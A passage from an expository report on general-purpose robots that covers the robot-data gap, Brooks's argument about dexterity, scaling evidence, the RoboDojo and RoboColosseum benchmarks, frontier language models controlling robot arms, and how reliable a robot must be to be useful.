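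Contact is just as abrupt. A finger a tenth of a millimetre from the glass exerts no force on it, but once they touch, a tiny further movement produces a large force because glass barely gives. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. He adds that objects deform slightly when gripped and that friction depends on microscopic surface features that are extremely hard to measure. A simulation can therefore look perfect but get the physics wrong.

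Randomizing the simulated conditions works well for walking but helps less with holding objects. A policy that has to hold every glass in the simulated range will learn to grip hard enough for the slipperiest one, and it may then crush a paper cup. To do better, the robot has to find out how slippery each object is.

People rely on touch to handle objects. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of them detect the faint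 vibration of an object starting to slip.

Robot hands have far fewer sensors than the 17,000 in a human hand. Scientific American describes a four-fingered hand from the University of California, San Diego, with 16 simple contact sensors that cost about $12 each. It could still manipulate unfamiliar objects, from a soup can to a rubber duck, by touch alone. Some tasks therefore need fewer sensors than a human hand has, although turning a rubber duck is much easier than striking a match.

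### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg believes that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. To show how far off that might be, he compares the data available for language models with the data available for robots.

He starts with the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would read about 13 trillion words in that time. Robot training needs video matched with motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of it. That is consistent with the 10,000 hours, or 1.1 years, behind Physical Intelligence's π0. Many people and robots working in parallel had collected the one-year dataset in a little under a year. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a language model, and collection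 continues at one year of data per year, the robot will arrive in 100,000 years.

The 100,000-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that data is collected at a constant rate. If the amount collected doubled every year and nothing else changed, the total after *n* years would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ⁿ − 1 years of data, which passes 100,000 in the seventeenth year. The calculation is therefore useless as a forecast, and Goldberg doesn't really offer it as one, but it does convey how small the robot datasets of 2025 were.

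A robot also probably doesn't need as much data as a language model. Measuring data in years ignores its variety, and a year spent folding the same towel teaches much less than a year spread over a thousand homes. Robot policies also start from models that have already learned from the web. A five-year-old has been awake for less than three years and can already mostly put toys away. On Moravec's account, though, evolution had done most of the child's training in advance.

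Developers can try to close the gap by collecting data in several ways, each of which leaves something out. Fan's strategy at NVIDIA combines internet data, simulation and recordings from real robots, according to Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab*.

| Method | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images with every joint command | Most force and touch |
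| Cameras worn by workers | Ordinary work from the worker's viewpoint | Motor commands, force and touch |
| Robot hand attached to a glove | Finger movements together with the robot hand's touch readings | Forces that the person feels and controls through the arm |
| Internet video | People doing almost everything, with about 35,000 years of video on YouTube | Precise movement in three dimensions |
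| Simulation | As many attempts as the developer can afford to compute | Accurate contact and friction |
| Robots doing paid work | Real objects and real failures | Variety, since most such robots do one job |

Goldberg favours the last method. He wants companies to combine neural networks with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry and physics, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can then collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that have sorted more than 100 million packages. They still drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help. Sorting parcels also involves few of the skills a robot would need to make beds. Goldberg hopes that robots can progress from each skill they master to a similar one, as Ambi's went from sorting packages to stacking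 them.

### Brooks's argument about dexterity

Brooks's September 2025 essay makes a more fundamental objection than Goldberg's. Goldberg thinks robots have too little data, while Brooks thinks most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing from it, in which case collecting more won't help much.

He says the business case for humanoids is that they could take over people's jobs without any change to the workplace. To do that, they must use their hands about as well as people do. Companies hope to achieve this through end-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole path from input to output, because it worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language.

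Brooks replies that none of these networks started from raw signals. Engineers cut recorded speech into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. They built image networks to recognize a cat the same way anywhere in a picture. They divided text into about 50,000 kinds of word fragment, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, first turns each fragment into 12,288 numbers. Much of this preparation drew on long experience of storing and sending speech, pictures and writing for others to understand. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch, so a person can't record the feel of a ripe peach and play it back to a friend.

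Brooks thinks video is the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train humanoids on recordings of people doing tasks, and Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras. Such video may show where every finger goes but not how hard it presses. Brooks prefers experiments like one at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away and controls the robot's fingers with their own. The person feels forces at the joints while sensors on the robot hand record the contact.

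Brooks suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Someone feeling for keys in a bag, for example, keeps searching past the phone and the coins and stops when they feel the keys. A robot would have to learn both how to make such plans and how to adjust them by touch, rather than a policy that maps current sensor readings to an immediate action.

Brooks's history of AI proves less than he wants. Language models became fluent without the physical experience that nearly everyone had thought they would need, and he admits that this surprised him too. A commenter on his blog asked whether robots might learn dexterity from video as language models learned language from text. Listing how engineers prepared the text doesn't rule that out. The same commenter added, fairly, that no dataset for dexterity is anywhere near the size of the internet.

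The point about data is much stronger, as the wet glass shows. Readers objected that people can manage without touch, and one cited a woman born without it who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks answered that she can't do everything other people's hands do, such as reach into a pocket she can't see into and pull out the right object. Another reader suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors could replace touch. Brooks said he didn't object to that, and that he was criticizing training with ordinary cameras alone. His conclusion is therefore narrower than his title, because the argument might not apply at all to a humanoid with good force sensors.

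It may not apply to many chores either. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, points out that folding a towel takes only a pinching grip and a precision of one to three centimetres, and a camera can show whether the grip worked. Holson has also proposed a "Robot Olympics" of harder chores, including washing a greasy pan and turning socks inside out. Physical Intelligence has since fine-tuned a policy on these challenges. Such training can show whether a robot without human-like touch can learn a given chore, but Brooks's complaint is that robot hands don't generalize beyond the tasks they have practised.

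His claim about learning the wrong thing fits current systems least well. π0.5 generates a text description of its next step before it moves, which is a plan of sorts, and Figure's fastest control loop already corrects for contact. Neither is the same as detecting that a glass is slipping and changing the plan, but developers no longer rely on mapping images directly to movements.

### The case for scale

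Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA believe that the approach behind chatbots will make humanoids capable within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Chatbots improved predictably as their developers added data and computing power. If robots improve the same way, an imperfect method with enough data may outperform a better method with little data.

There is some evidence that variety in a robot's training data matters much more than repetition. In work published in 2025, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. A policy's performance in new places and with new objects roughly followed a power law in the number of places and objects it had trained on, while further demonstrations with the same object soon stopped helping. On two tasks, the policies succeeded about 90% of the time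 in new environments. This agrees with Physical Intelligence's test of π0.5, in which leaving out the recordings from other homes reduced performance the most.

Under a power law, adding training environments would reduce failures predictably, but each further tenfold reduction would take many more environments. Suppose the failure rate falls as *N*^(−*b*), where *N* is the number of training environments and *b* is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration). Cutting failures from 10% to 1% would then take 100 times as many environments, and cutting them from 10% to 0.1% would take 10,000 times as many.

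Generalist AI, an American start-up, reported a much larger dataset in November 2025. It said it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It also reported that its policy's errors in predicting the next action fell along a power law as the data grew. These are company claims, and predicting the next action more accurately does not guarantee that a robot will finish a chore. Still, the dataset is about thirty times the size of the one in Goldberg's estimate, published less than three months earlier. If Generalist kept adding data at the same rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years.

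A working fleet could collect data much faster. If 10,000 robots each recorded 16 hours a day, they would produce about 6,700 years of data annually and close Goldberg's gap in 15 years. But nobody will pay to run that many general-purpose robots until they are useful, and they need the data to become useful. This is why Goldberg wants to begin with parcels. Companies could instead accept losses by subsidizing the first fleet or having remote operators do part of the work.

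Human video avoids that problem because people are already doing the chores. World models are meant to get more out of that video. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, such as what a robot's cameras will show after a certain movement, so that the robot can compare several movements before making one. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only about 62 hours of robot recordings. With it, robot arms did the simple task of picking up and placing objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. But video doesn't record touch, so a model trained only on video may be unable to tell a firmly held glass from one that is about to slip.

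The results so far suggest that scale helps robots cope with new rooms and objects, an ability Brooks's argument barely addresses. There is much less evidence that scale helps with tasks that depend on force. If a robot trained only on video could, for example, strike matches from an unfamiliar box as quickly as a person, that would be evidence against Brooks's argument.

### Do robot hands match human hands?

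In October 2026 Agilink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, showed a robot hand doing silk embroidery. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the hand, the OmniHand 3 Ultra, learned to split silk strands, thread a needle and stitch, with training from the embroidery master Fu Xianghong. This alone does not show that robot hands have caught up with human ones.

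The best robot hands come close to human hands in range of motion. Researchers at ETH Zurich used a commercial hand with 20 powered joints across its five fingers, which allow about as many independent movements as human fingers and a thumb can make. *Creepy Robot Hand Crawls Across Desks, Types And Plays Retro PC Games* (Leong, 2026) describes how they trained it in simulation to crawl on its fingertips. The hand could also press assigned keys on a keyboard without seeing them, but its 90% accuracy is poor for typing. AthenaZero juggles with hands that have only six independent movements each, so the number of joints doesn't reliably indicate what a hand can do.

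The embroidery is only indirect evidence of sensitivity. Handling silk thread without snapping it takes fine control of force, but a camera can see the needle and thread, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the hand relied on touch. Brooks's example of the unseen pocket would be a better test, because a robot would have to recognize the keys by touch and pull them out without a camera.

A hand also has to be strong and durable. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers robust, forceful and durable enough for real industrial work, and that the two-fingered gripper from the 1960s was still the dominant robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of this gripper. Goldberg says in *Marketing's Paradox*, from the American automation trade association A3, that robots now move around very well but remain far behind in dexterity.

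### What better AI models would change

General AI models have improved much faster than robot hands, and some of that progress carries over to robots. A better model can recognize more unusual objects and plan longer chores. It might also extract precise three-dimensional movement from ordinary video, which Goldberg did not expect anyone to do in the foreseeable future. Robots could then be trained on YouTube's 35,000 years of video.

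The largest gain would come from a model that learned more from each example. Children show that a few years of experience can be enough to learn everyday physical skills, given the right starting point. If a robot could learn a chore from five demonstrations, the data gap would matter much less, however slowly the data was collected.

More general knowledge alone would probably help less. Training π0.5 on web data made almost no difference to how well it did ordinary cleaning, so the robot was apparently not held back by a lack of knowledge such as what a sponge is for.

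Other obstacles are in the hardware. Some forces leave no trace in an image, and no model can recover them from it, so the robot needs sensors in its fingers or some other way to measure force. Robots may also stay expensive. Computer chips became cheaper as engineers made their parts smaller, but a robot arm can't shrink in the same way because it still has to lift a full saucepan. Brooks, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), estimates that today's robots are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, which might allow a fourfold cut in price. This probably ties price too closely to size, because mass production can make a robot cheaper without making it smaller. But Brooks is right that better software doesn't make a gearbox cheaper. Software might help engineers design a better one, but they would still have to build it and run it for months to find out how soon it wears out.

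## How is a robot's generality tested, and how do current robots score?

Testing a robot's generality requires varied conditions, but varying them makes it harder to compare robots. Suppose one laboratory's robot puts away mugs in a bright kitchen and succeeds 80% of the time, while another's puts away wine glasses in a dim kitchen and succeeds 50% of the time. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the first robot is better or had an easier task. If both laboratories used the same kitchen, mugs and starting positions, their scores would be comparable, but they would only measure how well the robots perform in that kitchen.

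Trials are expensive because somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt, so researchers often run only a few. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RoboLab* that when a robot succeeds in about half of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 30 percentage points either way, so the robot's true success rate might be as low as 20% or as high as 80%.

### Tests in simulation

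A simulator can rerun exactly the same scene with only the lighting changed, and nobody has to reset the table. But a policy can learn the simulator rather than the task. Yang and colleagues criticize some popular benchmarks for training and testing policies in nearly identical simulated scenes, so a high score may show little more than familiarity with those scenes.

A team mostly from NVIDIA built RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks that involve picking up and placing objects. They tested policies trained on recordings of a real robot arm, with no training in the simulator. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did best, completing the task in 28.0% of attempts. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 7.2%, and the older π0 in 5.0%.

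The success rate of π0.5 fell to 15.3% when Yang and colleagues made the instructions vaguer but kept the same scenes and goals. This is a serious weakness in a household robot, because people rarely word their requests precisely. On the most complex tasks, π0.5 completed 13.5% of attempts but received 44% of the available partial credit, so it often got partway through a task before failing.

The team also varied the conditions in two easy tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Changes in lighting barely affected π0.5, which still succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts. Moving the camera on the robot's wrist reduced its success rate to 60%, and scattering the objects up to 30 centimetres from their usual places reduced it to 62.5%. π0 never succeeded under shadows or overexposure, although the paper describes current models as robust to lighting.

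X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark with 44 tasks, including some that need two arms, memory or tools. The Chinese company trained every policy on the same simulated demonstrations, then tested each one in conditions similar to the training and in new ones. The company's own policy did best, but its success rate fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in new ones.

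The results behind that average varied widely by task. The same policy's success rate fell from 97.5% in familiar conditions to 87.5% in new ones when putting fruit in a basket, but from 90% to zero when putting a cup on a plate and from 90% to 2.5% when opening a door. An owner who had seen this robot do all three tasks in a showroom could not tell from that which ones it could still do at home.

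X Square Robot also checked whether its simulator predicts real performance. It trained a policy only on real recordings and ran it on eight tasks, both in simulation and on a physical robot. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.96 on the five easier tasks, but the simulator was sometimes badly wrong on the harder ones. For example, the real robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf 70% of the time, while the simulated one never did. When the simulated robot fumbled, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the policy could not handle folded glasses.

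This check covers one policy on eight tasks. It supports using the simulator to find out which tasks are hard for a policy, but not using it to decide which of two policies is better.

Most of these tasks take place at a table. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge was closer to housework. A two-armed robot had to do 50 long chores in simulated homes, moving between rooms. The organizers supplied 10,000 demonstrations. Ilia Larchenko and two colleagues won with a score of 26%, using a policy built on π0.5. The score gives partial credit for unfinished chores, so the share of chores completed was lower.

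### People controlling the same robots

A score of 26% is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks are. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison by having expert teleoperators attempt the same tasks using the same robots.

The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks. The researchers trained 30 policies on about 100 demonstrations per task, then tested them. The best policy, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had an average success rate of 8.80%, compared with 76.03% for the human operators.

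Eight of the tasks test generality most directly, because the policies received no demonstrations of them. These tasks required skills that appeared in the training data, such as grasping, but with new goals. π0.5 had the highest success rate of any policy on these tasks, at 1.67%, compared with 79.75% for the operators.

In twelve other tasks, Chen and colleagues varied the backgrounds, lighting, target objects and clutter, with up to 25 distracting objects on the table. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest score in the standard scenes, 21.98 out of 100 including partial credit, but it fell to 1.57 in the varied scenes, well below π0.5, which fell from 20.92 to 5.82.

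RoboDojo also includes 18 tasks on physical robots, for which the researchers chose comparability over variety. They fixed the positions of the arms, cameras and lights. Before each trial, a person arranged the objects to match a transparent picture of the correct layout overlaid on the live camera image. Three people then scored every recording without knowing which policy had produced it. π0.5 again came first of ten policies, completing 12.8% of its 180 trials, while the human operators completed all of theirs.

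This result is relevant to the dispute over hands because the human operators used the same arms, grippers and time limits as the policies. Better control would therefore be enough for these 18 tasks, which include hanging up mugs and inserting a charger. The result doesn't show that a simple gripper is enough for housework in general, because Chen and colleagues had to choose tasks that the robots could physically do, and each operator had more than 1,500 hours of practice.

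### Comparing robots in pairs

Another way to handle the trade-off is to test policies in pairs and vary the conditions only between pairs. An evaluator sets up any task in any room, runs one policy, puts everything back and runs another, so both face the same difficulty.

RoboArena (2025) did this at seven academic institutions, using one type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own tasks and did not know which two policies they were comparing. After 612 comparisons, RoboArena's ranking was closer to one based on exhaustive testing than a conventional single-site ranking was, according to *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

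Turning pairs into a ranking usually involves the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

Suppose robot A wins 75 of its 100 comparisons with robot B. The model then rates A three times as strong as B, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%. If B is twice as strong as robot C, then A is six times as strong as C and should beat it 6/7 of the time, or about 86%. The model can therefore rank robots that have never been compared directly. Leaderboards often convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a threefold difference is about 191 points.

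The formula depends only on the ratio of the two robots' strengths, so multiplying both strengths by a thousand doesn't change the result. You therefore can't tell from a ranking whether a robot is good enough to use. Suppose robot A completes 99% of tasks and robot B about 97%. If their failures are independent and ties don't count, A wins three times as often as B. Now suppose A completes about 3% of tasks and B 1%. A still wins three times as often. The robots in each pair would be 191 points apart, although the first pair might be ready for a warehouse and the second would be useless.

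Yang and colleagues checked their simulator against RoboArena. Only four policies had been tested on both, and they ranked in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four policies would match one time in 24. The matching order also doesn't show that a policy with a 28% success rate in simulation would succeed 28% of the time on a real table.

### RoboColosseum

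RoboColosseum, published in November 2026, is a much larger test of the same kind. The National University of Singapore, Hugging Face and other partners placed robots in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They employed up to 30 full-time operators, who made 5,699 paired comparisons, each on a different task, at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026.

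They compared five VLAs with three frontier AI models, which are general-purpose systems built mainly for language and computer work. The VLAs were π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2. The frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. The robots were the SO-101, a cheap single arm; the Franka, a research arm; and the Bimanual-YAM, a pair of arms. None of the systems was trained on the tasks in this part of the study, the Open Track.

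No system completed more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories, which included moving objects, opening and closing things, and handling cloth. MolmoAct2 did best among the VLAs in all six, completing 6% to 13% of its attempts. The systems together succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that the operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10, where they also made very little partial progress.

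Some of that decline may be circular. The operators rated each task's difficulty in the same evaluation in which they watched two robots attempt it, and a task may seem harder after both robots have failed. But this can't explain the low success rate on tasks the operators rated easy.

Nguyen and colleagues did not rank the systems by wins alone. They used a Rasch model, which education researchers developed to score exams in which questions differ in difficulty. Each policy has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *β*, and

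P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*))).

A policy whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is two units lower succeeds about 12% of the time. The model estimates that a task was probably easy when both robots succeed and probably hard when both fail. A Bradley-Terry ranking would treat both outcomes as ties.

The rankings were more reliable for some robots than for others. The researchers repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For the Franka and the two-armed robot, both halves put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For the SO-101, the figure was 59%, and chance alone would give 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the SO-101, but the halves agreed so little that its exact position there doesn't mean much.

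The researchers also needed fewer comparisons when they focused on pairs of systems whose order was still uncertain. They reproduced about 90% of the final order with 400 to 500 comparisons, versus roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly. These figures measure agreement with the study's own full ranking, so they show how quickly the ranking stabilizes, not whether it is correct.

There is also reason for caution about MolmoAct2's lead. RoboColosseum and MolmoAct2 have several researchers in common, and two of the three robots ran versions of all five VLAs that were trained on MolmoAct2's datasets. Hiding the systems' names from the operators guards against favouritism but not against an advantage from the training data. In RoboDojo's simulated tasks, with different training, MolmoAct2 came 20th of 30, with a success rate of 0.38%.

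### Frontier AI models as robot controllers

Surprisingly, frontier AI models did about as well as vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built for robots. Of 901 comparisons between a frontier model and a VLA, the frontier model made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than its VLA opponents, GPT-6 Astra made 11.0 points more, and Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

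These models choose one move at a time, whereas a VLA outputs a stream of motor commands. At each turn, the model receives the current camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, and it returns a target position for every joint with a short note explaining the move. Ordinary software then checks the target against the robot's limits and moves the arm there smoothly before the next turn. The model gets at most 30 turns, and it can also declare the task finished or give up. The human operator decides whether the task succeeded, regardless of what the model declares.

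Nguyen and colleagues gave the models no demonstrations or further training, so general knowledge can help a robot more than the test of π0.5 on ordinary cleaning suggested, where web data made almost no difference. This may be because a frontier model checks the scene after every movement and can reason about what went wrong, while most VLAs react only to what they currently see.

The comparison has weaknesses. Every decision requires an exchange with the model provider's servers, so the arm moves, stops and waits. An operator could probably tell such a robot from a VLA at a glance, even if the software hid its name. The pauses would also be a serious problem outside a test, because a robot that stops after each decision can pick up a cup but can't catch a falling one. The VLAs also failed often, so matching them was not a high bar.

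The result still matters for forecasts because general AI models are improving quickly for reasons unrelated to robots. If these models can control an arm directly, some of that improvement carries over to robots without anyone collecting more robot data. The models would need to become much faster, or a smaller policy would have to handle the quick movements.

### What 100 demonstrations can teach

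The other half of RoboColosseum, the Fine-tune Track, tests how well a policy learns a specific job. It adds a fourth robot, the walking humanoid Unitree G1, and has 20 tasks, five per robot. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each task and fine-tuned every VLA on them. Each policy then attempted each task 25 times in the same place where the demonstrations were recorded.

The table gives the share of attempts completed, followed by average progress, which includes partial credit.

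| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% / 89.0% | 42.4% / 56.4% | 20.0% / 52.6% | 0% / 22.7% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% / 85.4% | 84.0% / 91.2% | 93.6% / 97.2% | 0% / 16.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% / 71.8% | 54.4% / 78.2% | 49.6% / 72.1% | 0% / 19.8% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% / 58.8% | 16.0% / 44.8% | 75.2% / 89.1% | 0% / 13.3% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% / 55.2% | 40.8% / 59.4% | 30.4% / 48.3% | 0% / 23.2% |

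Fine-tuning greatly improved results on the three robots without legs. With the two-armed robot, π0.5 finished almost every attempt, including sweeping tissues into a dustpan and taking a bowl out of a microwave. This is encouraging for a company that needs a robot to do one job in one place, but it is little evidence of generality, because the policy had practised the same job in the same place.

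Even with practice, the results were uneven. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in a pen holder. MolmoAct2 succeeded with the marker 88% of the time but never opened the drawer far enough. It also brought a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it completely in only seven. Partial credit makes that look like a near success, which is reasonable for a researcher looking for the fault but less so for someone who needs the laptop closed.

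The best policy also depended on the robot. Kendall's *W* measures how far several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For *m* rankings of *n* policies,

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* measures how widely the policies' total ranks are spread. Here there are four robots and five policies. Adding each policy's ranks by average progress gives 8 for π0.5, 11 for GR00T N1.7, 11 for MolmoAct2, 14 for LingBot-VLA v2 and 16 for G0.5. If all four robots had produced the same order, the totals would have been 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. *S* is the sum of the squared differences from the average total of 12, which is 16 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 38. So *W* = 456 / 1,920, or 0.24.

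With four robots, random rankings would average a *W* of 0.25, so the measured agreement is no better than chance. This fits Bennett's argument that a score describes a whole robot in a particular kind of place. It doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over from one body to another, because there were only five policies and the tasks differed on every robot. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that the best policy on one robot will be the best on another.

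A policy's success without practice didn't predict its success after fine-tuning either. On the Franka, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the Open Track but first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second place to last. The two parts of the study used different tasks and starting versions of the policies, which may explain some of the reversal.

### The humanoid that finished nothing

The G1 had to put a plate in a rack, carry a box to a table, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up keys in real homes in Malaysia. It tried each task 25 times with each of five policies, and none of the 625 attempts succeeded.

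The five policies' average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, and the scoring explains much of it. Each task is divided into five to seven steps of equal weight. The first step is walking forward in four of the five tasks and squatting down in the keys task. A robot that did only the first step of every task would average about 18%, which is more than two of the five policies scored.

A G1 may still be able to fold a towel. A hundred demonstrations may be too few for a robot that has to balance and walk as well as use its hands, and the policies may have been trained on little humanoid data beforehand. Companies that build their own humanoids train on far more data. But the result is a good reason not to use backflips to judge how well Unitree's humanoids can do other tasks.

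### One policy, many scores

π0.5 took part in all of these 2026 tests, so its scores show how much the choice of test matters.

| Source | What π0.5 had to do | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated tabletop tasks, with no practice in the simulator | 28.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same tasks with vague instructions | 15.3% |
| X Square Robot | Simulated tests of generalization, in familiar conditions | 41.4% |
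| X Square Robot | The same tests in new conditions | 18.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 42 simulated tasks | 6.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 18 real tasks, after practice | 12.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five real tasks with two arms, after practice | 93.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five real tasks with a humanoid, after practice | 0% |

The policy's success rate can truthfully be reported as 94% or as zero, depending on the test. Practice doesn't explain all of the difference. With about 100 demonstrations per task, the policy completed 12.8% of RoboDojo's real trials and 93.6% of the trials on RoboColosseum's two-armed robot. RoboDojo's tasks, such as taking apart LEGO and packing a backpack, are harder than RoboColosseum tasks such as sweeping up two tissues. A success rate means very little unless the reader knows what the tasks were, how much the robot had practised them, and where.

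### Trials in unfamiliar homes

The most relevant test for a household robot is in a home it has never seen. Developers have run the best-known of these tests themselves.

Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on data from between 3 and 104 environments, then tested them on chores such as putting dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket, in rooms absent from the data. Performance generally rose with the number of environments. With about 100, π0.5 did nearly as well as a comparison version that had trained in the test rooms.

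This result is encouraging because 100 homes is not many. It suggests that for simple tidying, a company may not need data from a customer's own home. Fanqi Lin and colleagues similarly found that variety in the training environments matters more than repetition. But only the rooms were new in testing, not the chores, and the robot was scored on its progress through each chore rather than on finishing it. A policy that performs equally well in new and familiar homes may also still perform badly in both.

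On 17 September 2026, Figure reported a larger trial, which tested Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes. Figure ran the trial itself and claimed a success rate of 56%, compared with 9% for the baseline.

If the figures are right, this is a big improvement. Thirty homes is also a far better sample than the one or two kitchens shown in most robot videos. But the sample is still small if a robot tends to succeed at most chores in some homes and fail at most chores in others. Counting each home as a single result would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. A robot with a 56% success rate also still fails at nearly half of its chores.

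Figure's 56% and the 13% ceiling in RoboColosseum don't show that Figure is ahead, because Figure trained its policy for the chores in its test, though in other places, while RoboColosseum's operators could invent any feasible task on the spot. A fair comparison would require Helix 2.5 and the other policies to attempt the same chores in the same homes.

### What a test of all six quantities would need

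Each of these tests measures only some of the criteria used earlier to define practical general intelligence (breadth, novelty, reliability, speed, human help and harm), and the missing parts are fairly clear.

RoboColosseum's Open Track comes closest to a good test of breadth and novelty, because people unconnected with most of the policies chose thousands of tasks in ordinary places. But its arms stood on tables and trolleys, so they couldn't be tested on tasks like fetching something from upstairs. The operators also chose tasks that suited the robot and the objects to hand, whereas an independent list of chores would include the hard ones.

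Two systems each attempted every Open Track task once, which is enough to estimate average performance over many tasks but not to show whether a robot can do any one of them reliably. The Fine-tune Track repeated each task 25 times, but in a familiar place. The tests lack a trial in which a robot repeats the same chore many times in many homes that are new to it. Continuous-operation tests such as PhAIL measure reliability over longer periods, but on a narrower range of work.

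None of the tests compares a robot's speed with that of an adult doing the job by hand. Most set a time limit, often between 20 seconds and two and a half minutes, and give no extra credit for finishing early. RoboDojo's human operators did the tasks by controlling the robots, which is probably much slower than using their own hands.

The scores leave out most of the human help that robots receive. Nobody steers the robot during an attempt, but people record the demonstrations beforehand and put the objects back afterwards. RoboDojo's 1,800 real demonstrations total about 18 hours for 18 tasks, or about an hour per task, not counting the time spent resetting the scene. At that rate, teaching a robot 200 chores would take about 200 hours of recording.

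Test scores almost entirely leave out whether a robot causes harm. In RoboColosseum, operators stopped a robot that was about to damage itself or something else, and the attempt counted as a failure with no progress. For safety reasons, they ended LingBot-VLA v2's drawer trials after one attempt and GR00T N1.7's microwave trials after nine. Both policies scored zero on those tasks. A dangerous robot can therefore get the same score as one that stays still, although a family would much prefer the one that stays still.

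The main obstacle to running the illustrative home test described earlier is now persuading companies to take part, rather than completing enough trials. Companies would have to send their robots to homes they didn't choose, for chores they hadn't seen, and let someone else publish the score. The test needs 4,000 attempts, and RoboColosseum's operators supervised more than 11,000 in 41 days, although those attempts were much shorter than most household chores.

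## How reliable must a robot be before it is useful?

RoboColosseum's best result after practice was 93.6%, for π0.5 on a two-armed robot. Whether that is close to what a customer would accept depends on how many such tasks make up the job and what happens when one fails.

### From one step to a whole job

Suppose clearing up after dinner takes 50 steps, such as picking up a plate or opening the dishwasher, and a robot completes each step 98% of the time. If every step has to succeed and the failures are independent, the robot has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of finishing the whole job. Under the same assumptions, a robot that completes each step with probability *p* finishes a job of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*.

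| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Going from 98% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement, but it means failing a twentieth as often.

A home robot that does 30 chores a day and completes 99% of them will fail about once every three days, or 110 times a year. Most people could tolerate a towel on the floor twice a week, but not a flooded bathroom. The success rate is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't tell from it which robot they are getting.

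### Retries and correlated failures

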